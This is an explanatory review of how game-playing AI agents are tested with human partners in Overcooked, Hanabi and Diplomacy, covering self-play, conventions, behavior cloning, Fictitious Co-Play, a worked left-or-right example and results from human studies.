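# Playing with human partners as a test of human-compatible agent behavior

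## What a human-partner test is and what it could measure

A human-partner test evaluates a game-playing AI agent by pairing it with people. Researchers recruit players who have never played with the agent, have each of them play one or more games with it, and average the results. The test matters most in games where players gain by working together. An agent's result in these games depends on how well its choices fit its partner's, so an agent that plays very well with copies of itself can do badly with an unfamiliar partner.

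The average is the agent's human-partner score. An agent might score well because it plays like people do, because people can predict its actions, or because it adapts to each partner. It might also score well because it is so good at the game that the partner hardly matters, or because people quickly learn its habits and work around them. We cannot tell these cases apart from the score alone, so each needs its own, more direct measurement.

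### Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned the video game Overcooked into a research environment. Two cooks share a grid kitchen. At every time step, each cook moves a square, stays put, or interacts with what is in front of them. The cooks put three onions into a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 steps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. Because the players always receive the same reward, Overcooked is a common-payoff game. Five kitchens have become standard. The last column below gives the scores that Carroll and colleagues took as roughly what one person could score alone.

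| Kitchen | What it demands | Rough solo score in about 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not colliding in a tight shared space | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what their side of the kitchen favors | 280 |
| Coordination Ring | Getting past each other on a loop | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing things over, since neither cook can serve a dish alone | 160 |
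| Counter Circuit | Seeing that onions can go across the counter instead of around it | 180 |

Hanabi is a common-payoff card game for two to five players. It is hard because players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per color in ascending order. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint, which points out all of one teammate's cards of a chosen color or rank. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team regains one for each discard or completed stack. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that much earlier research let teams keep their points after three wrong plays. They also calculate that a team can give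 at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out both the color and the rank of 25 cards. Good teams therefore also draw inferences from why a partner chose one action over another.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running a European power of the early twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which hold supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Players write their orders in private and reveal them simultaneously, and there are no dice. Every unit is equally strong, so a unit needs support from another to overpower an opponent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, Germany orders its army in Munich there too, and neither gets in. If a French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and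 takes Burgundy, unless Italy cuts the support by attacking Marseille from Piedmont.

A player may support anybody's unit, which is the main way allies help each other. The support order must match the order given to that unit. In an example from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a French player supports an English attack from Belgium to Ruhr. If England orders something else, the support is wasted. In Diplomacy with talk, players negotiate before each round of orders. In the "no-press" version they send no messages, but Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *No Press Diplomacy* that orders still work as signals: players can propose an alliance with a support order, and can communicate something even with an order that the rules make impossible. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, in which players gain from cooperating because none can expect to win without help, but have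 conflicting interests because only one can win.

### Partners in training and partners in the test

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. In self-play, a training program improves the policy by having it play with or against copies of itself. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn through self-play to swerve out of each other's way. Robots may learn to swerve left in one training run and right in another, and those trained in the same run don't crash into each other. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs, and in this example they crash half the time.

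Swerving left is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partners share it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they pull the same one. A practiced pair can earn the point every time, while strangers choosing at random average 0.1 points. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together.

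Human Hanabi players have more intricate conventions, such as the "finesse". A player gives a hint that will tempt one teammate to play a card too early. Another teammate, whose turn comes first, sees this and infers that the hint only makes sense if they hold the missing card themselves, probably as the one they drew last. They play it, which makes the first teammate's card playable, and the team gets two cards onto the stacks for one hint token. If the players do not reason this way, the same hint leads the team to lose a life.

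Behavior cloning produces a policy by training a model to copy recorded human actions through supervised learning. Carroll and colleagues collected roughly 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a network to assign a probability to each of the six possible actions, given the state of the kitchen, and to make the action the person had taken more likely. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a model on each. One model was an agent's practice partner. The other was a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person, and was the partner in simulated tests, so the agent was never tested with the model it had practiced with.

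A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or group of players whose behavior is fixed. If one cook only carries onions, the best response is for the other to do all the plating and serving, but that would work poorly with a cook who likes to plate. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) approximated a best response for Diplomacy by training one player to win against six that imitated people.

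Designers have other ways to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. They can train it with a partner population, a varied set of simulated partners, so that it cannot rely on any one partner's habits. They can also keep it close to an anchor policy, a policy that imitates humans, by subtracting a larger penalty from its reward the further its choices depart from that policy.

### The score and what to compare it with

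Write π for the agent's policy, h for a person, and J(π, h) for the return the two can expect from a game, that is, the total reward averaged over chance. The human-partner score is then

S(π) = E[ J(π, h) ], with h drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of people from which the test recruits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, write the objective of zero-shot coordination in the same way, with a set of unseen partners, all equally likely, in place of D.

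In Diplomacy, h stands for the other six players and J for the agent's own share of the points. When a game ends in a draw, a common rule gives player i the share C<sub>i</sub>² / ΣC<sub>j</sub>², where C<sub>i</sub> is player i's number of supply centers. If five players survive with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centers, the leader gets 100/250, or 40%, of the points, although the leader holds only 29% of the centers.

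The result depends heavily on D. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site and excluded 41 games, including broken recordings and games in which people ignored the soup and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. Their main result is therefore an average over people who were trying to cook. Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 players, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. They seated one agent with six anonymous people, who knew that a machine was playing but not which player it was. If the people had known, they might have joined forces to eliminate the agent, and its score would have reflected that.

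An Overcooked score of 120 means six soups. Whether six is good depends on what else could have happened in that kitchen.

S(π) can be compared with J(π, π), the agent's score with a copy of itself, which behaves exactly as the agent's partner did in self-play training. The difference is how much the score drops when a person replaces the copy. The agent is not responsible for the whole drop, because people are slower than programs and make more mistakes. Even a perfect partner for a person would usually score lower with that person than two well-trained agents score together.

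Another comparison is the score two people get when they play together, which can be hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues had to take it from step 400 of much longer games, when the players had no reason to hurry. Measuring it is harder still in Hanabi. Bard and colleagues mention that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, and that people playing across a table pick up information from eye movements and hesitation.

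The score a person gets playing alone is a floor for judging a team's score. Carroll and colleagues used the solo scores in the table above to discard recordings of very weak pairs. The solo score for Cramped Room, scaled down to a 400-step game, is about 73, so if an agent's teams score 70 there, the human partners would have done about as well alone. The solo score for Forced Coordination is puzzling and can only be a rough filter, because neither cook can serve anything alone in that layout and the true floor is zero. Hanabi has no solo version. In Diplomacy, the natural baseline is an even share of one seventh, or about 14.3%.

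The ceiling is J(BR(h), h), the score of the best response to that person. Wang and colleagues argue that an average return is hard to interpret without it, because the best achievable score varies from partner to partner. Their measure, Best Response Proximity, divides the agent's score by this ceiling for each partner before averaging. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a beginner, where 80 was possible, and 120 with an expert, where 240 was possible. It appears to work better with the expert if we compare raw scores, but better with the beginner if we compare the ratios, 0.75 and 0.5. The ceiling can't in practice be computed for a living person, since training a best response takes millions of steps of play with a partner who never tires or changes. Researchers compute it for simulated partners instead, as Carroll and colleagues did when they trained an agent with the human proxy itself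 and called the result a gold standard.

### What could lie behind a high score

**Human-likeness** is how closely the agent's choices match those people make in the same situations. Measuring it requires no live partner. Researchers can show the agent each position from human games it did not see in training and count how often its most probable action is the one the person chose. Bakhtin and colleagues did this with about 630 Diplomacy games. Cross-entropy is a finer measure. It is the average of −log π(a | s) over the actions a that people took in situations s, and it is large when the policy π gives almost no probability to what people did.

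Carroll and colleagues computed the same quantity in Overcooked but used it to measure partner prediction, or how well an agent predicts its partner's next action, by treating each policy as a forecast of the human partner. For a self-play agent the two measurements are the same, because its training in effect assumes a partner like itself. An agent trained with a human model may predict its partner fairly well and still behave nothing like a human.

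People can also judge human-likeness by looking at games. Bakhtin and colleagues showed three Diplomacy experts anonymized games played by four agents and asked which agent was strongest, which was most human-like, and which they would most like to cooperate with. Asking these questions separately was sensible because an agent that copies people faithfully will also copy their blunders.

**Predictability to humans** is how well people can foresee what the agent will do next. One could stop a game at chosen moments, ask the partner to predict the agent's next move, and count the correct answers. Ratings are easier to collect. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports players' ratings of predictability on a seven-point scale, separately from adaptability and from the game score. But a rating is an impression, and players whose team has just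 done well may rate the agent highly on everything. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds a count from the play itself, the number of blocked movement attempts per delivery. A low count could mean that people can foresee the agent's path, or that they have learned to keep well away from it.

An agent can be predictable without being human-like. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops a rating scale for cooperative partners, starts from the expectation that rules taken from human strategies make an agent more predictable to people than reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) does. This is plausible, but a cook who always circles the kitchen clockwise, whoever is in the way, is also easy to predict and behaves very unlike a person.

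**Adaptability** is how much an agent changes its play to suit its current partner. A test can measure this by changing the partner and keeping everything else the same. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) swaps the partner's policy midway through an episode and tracks the reward. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues propose giving the agent ten games that its future teammates have played among themselves before it joins them for a single game. Repeating the test without those ten games would show how much the agent gained from them. Players can also rate adaptability. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people rated separately whether the agent adapted to them, whether it was consistent and whether it was human-like.

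An agent that reacts to the current state of the kitchen is easily mistaken for one that adapts to its individual partner. For example, it may go to the free pot because its partner is standing at the other one, but it would do the same with any partner. Carroll and colleagues describe their human-trained agent as adaptive because of behavior like this, but its policy was fixed, and they list adapting to the individual during play as future work.

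**Individual skill** could produce a high score with little coordination. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility for Dota and Capture the Flag, competitive team games in which mixed teams of people and AI did well. The simplest check in Overcooked is to pair the agent with a partner who stands in a corner and does nothing. If the team scores nearly as much as it does with active people, little of the agent's score with people comes from coordination. The choice of kitchen matters because in Forced Coordination even a skilled agent can't make soup with an idle partner. Speed is also an individual skill, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* limited its agents to a rate of action that people can match.

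**People may adapt to the agent.** The person h in the formula is then not a fixed partner, because playing with π changes how h plays. Carroll and colleagues noticed people in Cramped Room learning to move out of the way of a self-play agent that always took the same route. Researchers can measure this by keeping the agent fixed, having the same person play with it repeatedly, and recording whether the score rises and the person's moves change. Some of the rise will come from practice at the game itself. If the score drops when researchers switch to an unfamiliar agent of similar quality, the lost part of the gain came from knowing the old agent.

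A study's design determines how much chance participants have to learn an agent's habits. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, each participant played all five kitchens with a single agent. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each participant played one 200-step episode with each of six agents. An agent with odd but learnable habits would probably look better after five kitchens than after one short episode.

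## Why success in self-play need not carry over to people

Self-play has produced programs that beat expert players at chess and Go, even though the programs trained only against copies of themselves and people play differently. This worked because chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same payoff, lack this property, so success in self-play at these games need not carry over to playing with people.

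### Why a minimax strategy is safe

A minimax strategy is the one with the best worst-case result. In an example from the lecture-note chapter *Strictly Competitive Games*, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the number where the row and column meet.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bottom | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Top earns the row player at least 3, while Bottom might earn only 1, so Top is the minimax choice. The column player could lose as much as 6 with Left or 5 with Right, but at most 3 with Middle, and so picks Middle. Neither player can do better by switching alone, so Top and Middle are best responses to each other and form a Nash equilibrium. If the column player mistakenly picks Left or Right, the row player gets 4 or 5 instead of 3.

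The same holds in every two-player zero-sum game. At an equilibrium, your opponent can't gain by switching strategies. Since your payoffs are opposed, a switch that doesn't help your opponent can't hurt you, so your equilibrium strategy guarantees you at least your equilibrium payoff. The chapter also proves that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give you the same payoff, and that your strategy from one equilibrium and your opponent's from another also form an equilibrium. So it doesn't matter which equilibrium your opponent's strategy comes from.

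In some games the safe strategy is random. If you choose rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, you break even on average against anybody, even someone who always plays rock. This is because a minimax strategy protects against strong opponents but doesn't exploit weak ones.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a minimax strategy. Real training stops somewhat short of an equilibrium, but the guarantee weakens only gradually. If no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching strategies, then no opponent, human or not, can reduce the agent's payoff by more than ε.

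Now suppose both players receive the same payoff. At an equilibrium, your partner still can't gain by being the only one to switch strategies. Because you share a payoff, the switch can't help you either, and it may hurt you badly. In the notation used earlier, if π is an equilibrium strategy in a balanced zero-sum game, J(π, h) is at least J(π, π). In a common-payoff game, if training has found the best possible joint play, J(π, h) is at most J(π, π), and the argument gives no useful lower bound.

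Diplomacy is a zero-sum game too, but it has seven players, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* notes that methods for it can't rely on the convenient properties of the two-player case. If Germany launches a foolish attack on France, both may lose while England gains. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, and it did badly in games with six agents built from human data. Self-play can still succeed without a guarantee. It has worked well in six-player poker, which Bakhtin and colleagues attribute to how adversarial that game is, but it runs into trouble when players need to cooperate.

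### The same mistake in two games

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small game trees. In both, the agent goes left or right, the person then goes left or right, and the game ends with a payoff for the agent.

In the competitive game, the person wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent expects that if it goes left, the person will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, so it goes right, where it expects to get 3. The person then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7.

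In the cooperative game, the agent and the person share a payoff and want it to be high. The agent goes left because this leads to the best outcome, 8, if the person then goes right. But the person goes left by mistake, and the pair gets 1, the worst outcome in the game.

An agent trained in self-play assumes that the person will play perfectly, whether as an opponent or a partner. Perfect play by an opponent is the worst case for the agent, so it does better than planned if the person makes mistakes. But when the person is a partner, perfect play is the best case, and mistakes lead to a worse result than the agent planned for.

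Suppose that going right in the cooperative game led to 3 or 7, as it does in the competitive one, and that the person picks the better reply with probability p. Going left then earns 8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 7p on average, and going right earns 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p. Left, the optimistic choice, is better only if p is above two thirds. An agent that has trained with copies of itself has met partners for whom p is close to 1, so it will go left even with a person who picks the better reply half the time, and will average 4.5 instead of the 5 it could have averaged by going right. An agent that always prepared for the worst would go right even with an excellent partner and never reach the 8.

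Carroll and colleagues also describe how this could happen in Overcooked. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the team would do best if the person fetched the onion and the agent served the soup, but the person seems to be going for a plate. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn around, so it keeps heading for the plates on its own side. Both are then fetching a plate for the same soup while the other pot still needs an onion.

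An agent could learn to allow for such mistakes if its training partners made them. But partners can also fail to coordinate when neither makes a mistake.

### Many workable conventions, few in use

Lerer and Peysakhovich follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating a convention as one of several possible equilibria of a coordination game. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings, in which some groups shake hands and others bow. Two conventions are incompatible if a player following one and partners following the other are not in equilibrium. Someone who bows when offered a handshake, for example, is following a convention that works only when the partner also follows it. Equilibria can't be incompatible in this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because combining the players' strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium.

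Agents trained by self-play settle on some convention, but nothing in the training steers them toward the one people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained groups of ten simulated drivers on a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another driver. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Drivers did well within their own group but worse when moved to a group that used the other side.

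When there are only two possible conventions, an agent has a fair chance of matching its future partners by luck, but that chance shrinks quickly as games allow more conventions. In another of their experiments, a speaker has to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, with 20 meaningless symbols available. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. If training were equally likely to end in any of them, a speaker and a listener from separate runs would share a code about once in 6,840 pairings.

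Bakhtin and colleagues write in their 2022 Diplomacy paper that people may use only a small subset of the conventions that would work. They conclude that even infinite computing power would not solve this problem for self-play. A self-play agent that could send free-form messages would almost certainly not end up writing English, however long it trained, because another code would work just as well between it and its copies.

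Conventions can also differ in quality, and self-play may settle on a poor one. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with a version of the Stag Hunt in which stepping on a plant earns an agent 1 point, and stepping on a stag earns both agents 5 if they do it at the same moment and nothing otherwise. Ordinary training never produced a pair that hunted together. Early in training, an agent that hunts earns nothing because the other isn't hunting yet, so both learn to stick to plants. A partner who tried to hunt with one of these agents would get no points for it.

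They addressed this by adding a few observed actions from the group the agent was about to join. In the traffic game, 20 observations were enough to get the agent onto the correct side of the road, though far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. The agent learns to drive through self-play and needs the observations only to learn which side to use. However, all the partners in these experiments were trained agents, and the method assumes that partners have already settled into an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues object that people may not play an equilibrium, because they play imperfectly.

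Hanabi provides evidence about real people's conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable, which no human would immediately understand. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for conventions that people use and agents don't. For every card played, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who read more into a hint than it literally contains fail less often than these probabilities predict, and Fukushima and Puphal call the difference the convention gap.

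The gap was 26.2 percentage points for people. Fukushima and Puphal compared this with the gap for agents trained at five levels of off-belief learning. Agents at the lowest level take past moves only at face value, while those at higher levels may read more into them. At the highest level, the gap reached 21.7 points. People and the highest-level agents were similar in most common situations. They differed most in rare ones where a hint touches one card but prompts the player to play another, as in the finesse. When the hint was a color, the gap in these situations was 61 points for people and 14 for the highest-level agents.

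The agents averaged 24.2 points a game with each other, while the people averaged 18.5. A person who gives one of these agents an indirect hint is therefore likely to see a very capable player fail to understand it. The human games came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so people who play casually with friends may have quite different ones.

Another option is to avoid arbitrary conventions altogether, which is the idea behind Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method. But *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that this can leave agents with no signal to coordinate on. For example, agents may still have to choose between left and right when both are equally good.

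### A constructed example: ten rounds of left or right

In this invented example, an agent and a person play ten rounds of a game. In each round, both choose left or right at the same time, and the team scores 1 point if they match. Each then sees what the other chose. In the first round, 70% of people choose left and 30% choose right.

An agent might play with two kinds of people. The first kind repeat their first choice for all ten rounds. The second kind copy the agent, so from the second round on they choose whatever it chose in the round before. The table shows the average score of each of four agents with each kind of person and with a copy of itself.

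| Agent | With people who never change | With people who copy | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses left 70% of the time, at random each round | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Always left | 7.0 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Always right | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Starts left, then copies the partner's last move | 9.7 | 7.0 | 10 |

When people never change their choice, the random agent matches them on the left with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That is 0.58 per round, or 5.8 over ten rounds. The always-left agent scores 10 with the 70% of people who chose left and 0 with the rest, so it averages 7.0. The always-right agent averages 3.0. The copying agent scores 10 with people who chose left and 9 with people who chose right, because it loses only the first round with them. Its average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

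When people copy the agent's previous choice, the random agent still scores 5.8. Its previous choice was left 70% of the time, and its next choice is independent of that one, so the chance of a match is again 0.58. The always-left agent matches 70% of people in the first round and everyone from the second round on, so it scores 0.7 + 9 = 9.7. The always-right agent matches 30% in the first round and everyone after that, so it scores 0.3 + 9 = 9.3.

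The copying agent scores 10 with the 70% of people who start on the left and 0 with the 30% who start on the right. The agent itself starts on the left, so when the person starts on the right and each copies the other, they swap sides every round and never meet. The agent's average score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0.

No agent can average more than 9.7 with either kind of person, because it can match at most 70% of them in the first round. So the copying agent is a best response to people who never change, and the always-left agent is a best response to people who copy.

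The random agent reproduces the human split between left and right exactly, but it does worse than an agent that always chooses left. If an agent chooses left with probability q, it matches a person who never changes with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. No real person in the example switches sides at random, but even a perfect imitation of a person does no better than the random agent. Two people who never change match in the first round with probability 0.58, and then they match either in every round or in none. The same is true of two people who copy. An agent that behaved exactly like a person of either kind would therefore average 5.8 with people of that kind. Bakhtin and colleagues make the general point that the best policy for cooperating with people should be closer to a best response to them than to a copy of them.

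The ranking of the agents depends on how people adapt. The copying agent ranks first with people who never change and third with people who copy. The always-right agent rises from last to second, and its score triples, although its behavior is the same. A researcher who saw only a score of 9.3 might credit the agent with coordination that the people supplied.

Suppose a designer trains an agent with simulated people who never adapt. The agent's best policy is to start left and copy, which will score 9.7 in simulation. If real people copy too, the agent will score 7.0, less than the simple always-left agent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their human-trained agent, which could not learn to take advantage of people's adaptation because its model of them did not adapt.

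Two players who both adapt can still coordinate if one of them waits before adapting. Suppose an agent chooses left in the first two rounds and only then starts to copy. With people who never change, it loses two rounds instead of one when they start on the right, and averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. With people who copy, it averages 9.7, because those who start on the right switch to left while the agent is still choosing left. If half of all people are of each kind, it averages 9.55, while the always-left agent and the agent that copies from the second round both average 8.35, so adapting helps here only if the agent first gives the person time to adapt.

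Human-likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score in this game. The perfect imitation scores 5.8 out of a possible 9.7. With people who copy, the always-right agent scores 9.3, although it never copies anyone and only a minority of them start on the right. Knowing what people tend to do still helps, because it is the reason to start on the left. For an agent that never changes sides, this knowledge adds 4 points with people who never change sides and 0.4 with people who copy.

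As the last column of the table shows, self-play is a poor guide to play with people. Three of the agents score a perfect 10 with their own copies but 3.0, 7.0 and 9.7 with people who never change. A low self-play score can also mislead. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), language models play a ten-turn lever-matching game with shuffled labels. Claude Opus 4.5 scored low with a copy of itself but did well with DeepSeek V3.2, whose written reasoning favored mirroring its partner.

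The example leaves out most of what makes real games hard. Real people don't follow one fixed rule, and someone who had swapped sides three times in a row would probably stop and wait. Left and right are equally good, so the players can't get stuck in a poor convention, as they can in the Stag Hunt. Everyone can carry out their choice perfectly, which removes differences in skill. The players also want the same thing, whereas a Diplomacy player who can foresee an ally's move may use that knowledge to attack.

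Mistakes also do little damage, and the feedback is immediate and complete. The copying agent loses one point in learning which side its partner prefers. In Hanabi, a player sees a partner's hint but not the reasoning behind it, and a few misunderstandings can make the team lose the whole game. Ten rounds also give an agent time to recover. If the game lasted a single round, the copying agent and the always-left agent would be identical, and both would average 0.7.

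## Overcooked experiments with real people

In the first human test with their Overcooked kitchens, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent worked better with people if it had trained with a model of people rather than with copies of itself. But they could not rule out that training with the model helped only because it put the agent in more varied situations. Later researchers built agents that got varied training from other sources, often without any human data, and tested those with people too.

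### Training with a copy of human play

Carroll and colleagues had between 12 (Forced Coordination) and 17 (Asymmetric Advantages) usable games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. Because this is little data for a neural network, they described each situation to the behavior-cloned models using 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the pots. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so a built-in rule made them act at random after three steps in the same spot. In three kitchens, most clones scored about as well when paired with copies of themselves as an average person does, but they scored much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

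In each kitchen, an agent called PPO<sub>BC</sub>, after the learning algorithm (Proximal Policy Optimization) and behavior cloning, trained with one clone. The clone controls one cook and never changes, so the agent can treat it as part of the kitchen and learn an approximate best response to it. Agents that started out with a competent clone often never learned to cook and let the clone earn all the points. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, the agent therefore began in self-play, then played more and more of its games with the clone, and finally played only with the clone.

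The experiments compared the agent trained with a clone of human play to three others: the clone itself, an agent trained in self-play, and an agent from population-based training. In population-based training, three agents practice in all possible pairings. After each round, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaces the worst.

Carroll and colleagues first paired each agent with the second clone, their human proxy, for 400 steps. The self-play and population-based agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and struggled to match the first clone. PPO<sub>BC</sub> did better than all of them. In two kitchens the researchers also tried agents that plan ahead instead of learning. A planner given the human proxy's exact policy worked well with it. A planner that used the first clone as its model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game,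 because the clone's behavior differed slightly from the proxy's and neither cook ever varied its choices. Even small errors in a human model can therefore hurt performance badly if the agent relies on the model completely.

The 60 people then played, each with only one type of agent: self-play, population-based or PPO<sub>BC</sub>. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and PPO<sub>BC</sub> scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues attribute its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the problem was instead that the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its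 partner.

In some kitchens, people scored significantly more with PPO<sub>BC</sub> than with another person. Carroll and colleagues didn't test the clone with people, but they reason that it would have done worse than PPO<sub>BC</sub> in these kitchens, since an imitator rarely outscores the people it imitates.

PPO<sub>BC</sub>'s lead over self-play is less secure than these figures suggest, because it depends on excluding 41 games, which the researchers identified by looking through the recordings. When these games, which had uncooperative players, are included, the effect of agent type shrinks (F(2,250) = 4.10). PPO<sub>BC</sub> still beats the population-based agent, but its lead over self-play narrowly misses significance (p = .06).

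Carroll and colleagues also used the games with people to test how well different policies predict human moves. They measured this by cross-entropy, where lower is better, and the clones did far better than the self-play and population-based agents. Guessing evenly among the six actions scores ln 6, or about 1.8, per move, and giving the person's actual move a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. The researchers counted any lower probability as one in a thousand. This mostly improved the scores of the self-play and population-based agents, which were most often confident and wrong, so the true gap is wider than the reported one.

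This result is consistent with the scores, because PPO<sub>BC</sub> trained with one of these better models of people. But the result is about predicting partners, so it does not show that PPO<sub>BC</sub> itself is human-like.

### Stubborn agents and helpful people

Carroll and colleagues describe several ways in which self-play agents failed, though they did not count how often these occurred. In Asymmetric Advantages, these agents used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents expected all traffic on a given part of the route to go in one direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference, so agents and people collided, and the agent kept pushing until the person gave way.

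PPO<sub>BC</sub> was more flexible. When it carried a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it carried onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

People also compensated for the agents' failings. In Cramped Room, for example, they learned to keep clear of the self-play agent's fixed route. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why PPO<sub>BC</sub> had a smaller lead with people than with the human proxy, which could not learn. If so, the self-play agent's score with people owes much to their adapting to it. Two agents with similar scores may then differ greatly in how much people had to adapt to them.

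The result has another possible explanation. Clones behave more randomly than self-play agents, so PPO<sub>BC</sub> encountered a wider range of situations in training, which might have helped even if the clone had been nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, yet its agents failed in much the same way. The planners made a new plan after every step, so unfamiliar situations could not degrade their play, but they also did worse without a good human model.

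The argument from population-based training is weak because the population had only three members, all trained with one another. Carroll and colleagues left the question open and proposed training a single agent through self-play in many different kitchens, which might force it to learn general ways of coordinating that also work with people.

### Varied partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the partners instead. They point out that agents that train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike, so a large population does not guarantee variety. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), keeps the partners apart:

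1. Thirty-two agents train separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point, so they can arrive at different conventions.
2. The program saves three snapshots of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
3. A new agent trains with partners drawn at random from this set. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

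The researchers compared FCP with self-play, with 32 agents trained together, and with their own version of PPO<sub>BC</sub>. Each of 114 participants played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens. Teams with FCP delivered the most soups on average (p < .001 in each comparison) and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. PPO<sub>BC</sub> again beat self-play.

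Training with the early snapshots raised FCP's average deliveries from 4.7 to 10.6 in simulated games with a human proxy, and from 1.0 to 8.6 with an untrained partner. People also delivered significantly fewer soups with the version that had trained only with experts. So an agent needed to train with partners who play badly as well as with experts who have different conventions. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spend most of a game standing still, which an agent trained only with experts will rarely have encountered.

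FCP agents used one pot 55.5% of the time and the other 44.5%, close to the human split of about 57 to 43, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. The split is a coarse sign of human-likeness, since two cooks can have similar splits and still choose different pots in the same situation.

FCP's win over the clone-trained agent supports the idea that variety among training partners matters, but it was not a strong test of the value of human data. Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per kitchen, and they used half of these for the human proxy. The result shows that training with 96 simulated partners can work better than training with a single clone based on very little data.

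In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built both agents themselves and found the opposite ranking. They tested the agents in Counter Circuit and in a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The clone-trained agent scored more than twice as much as FCP in both kitchens. But this FCP agent had trained with snapshots of only eight agents instead of 32, and the clones had more human data to learn from. Either difference might explain the reversal.

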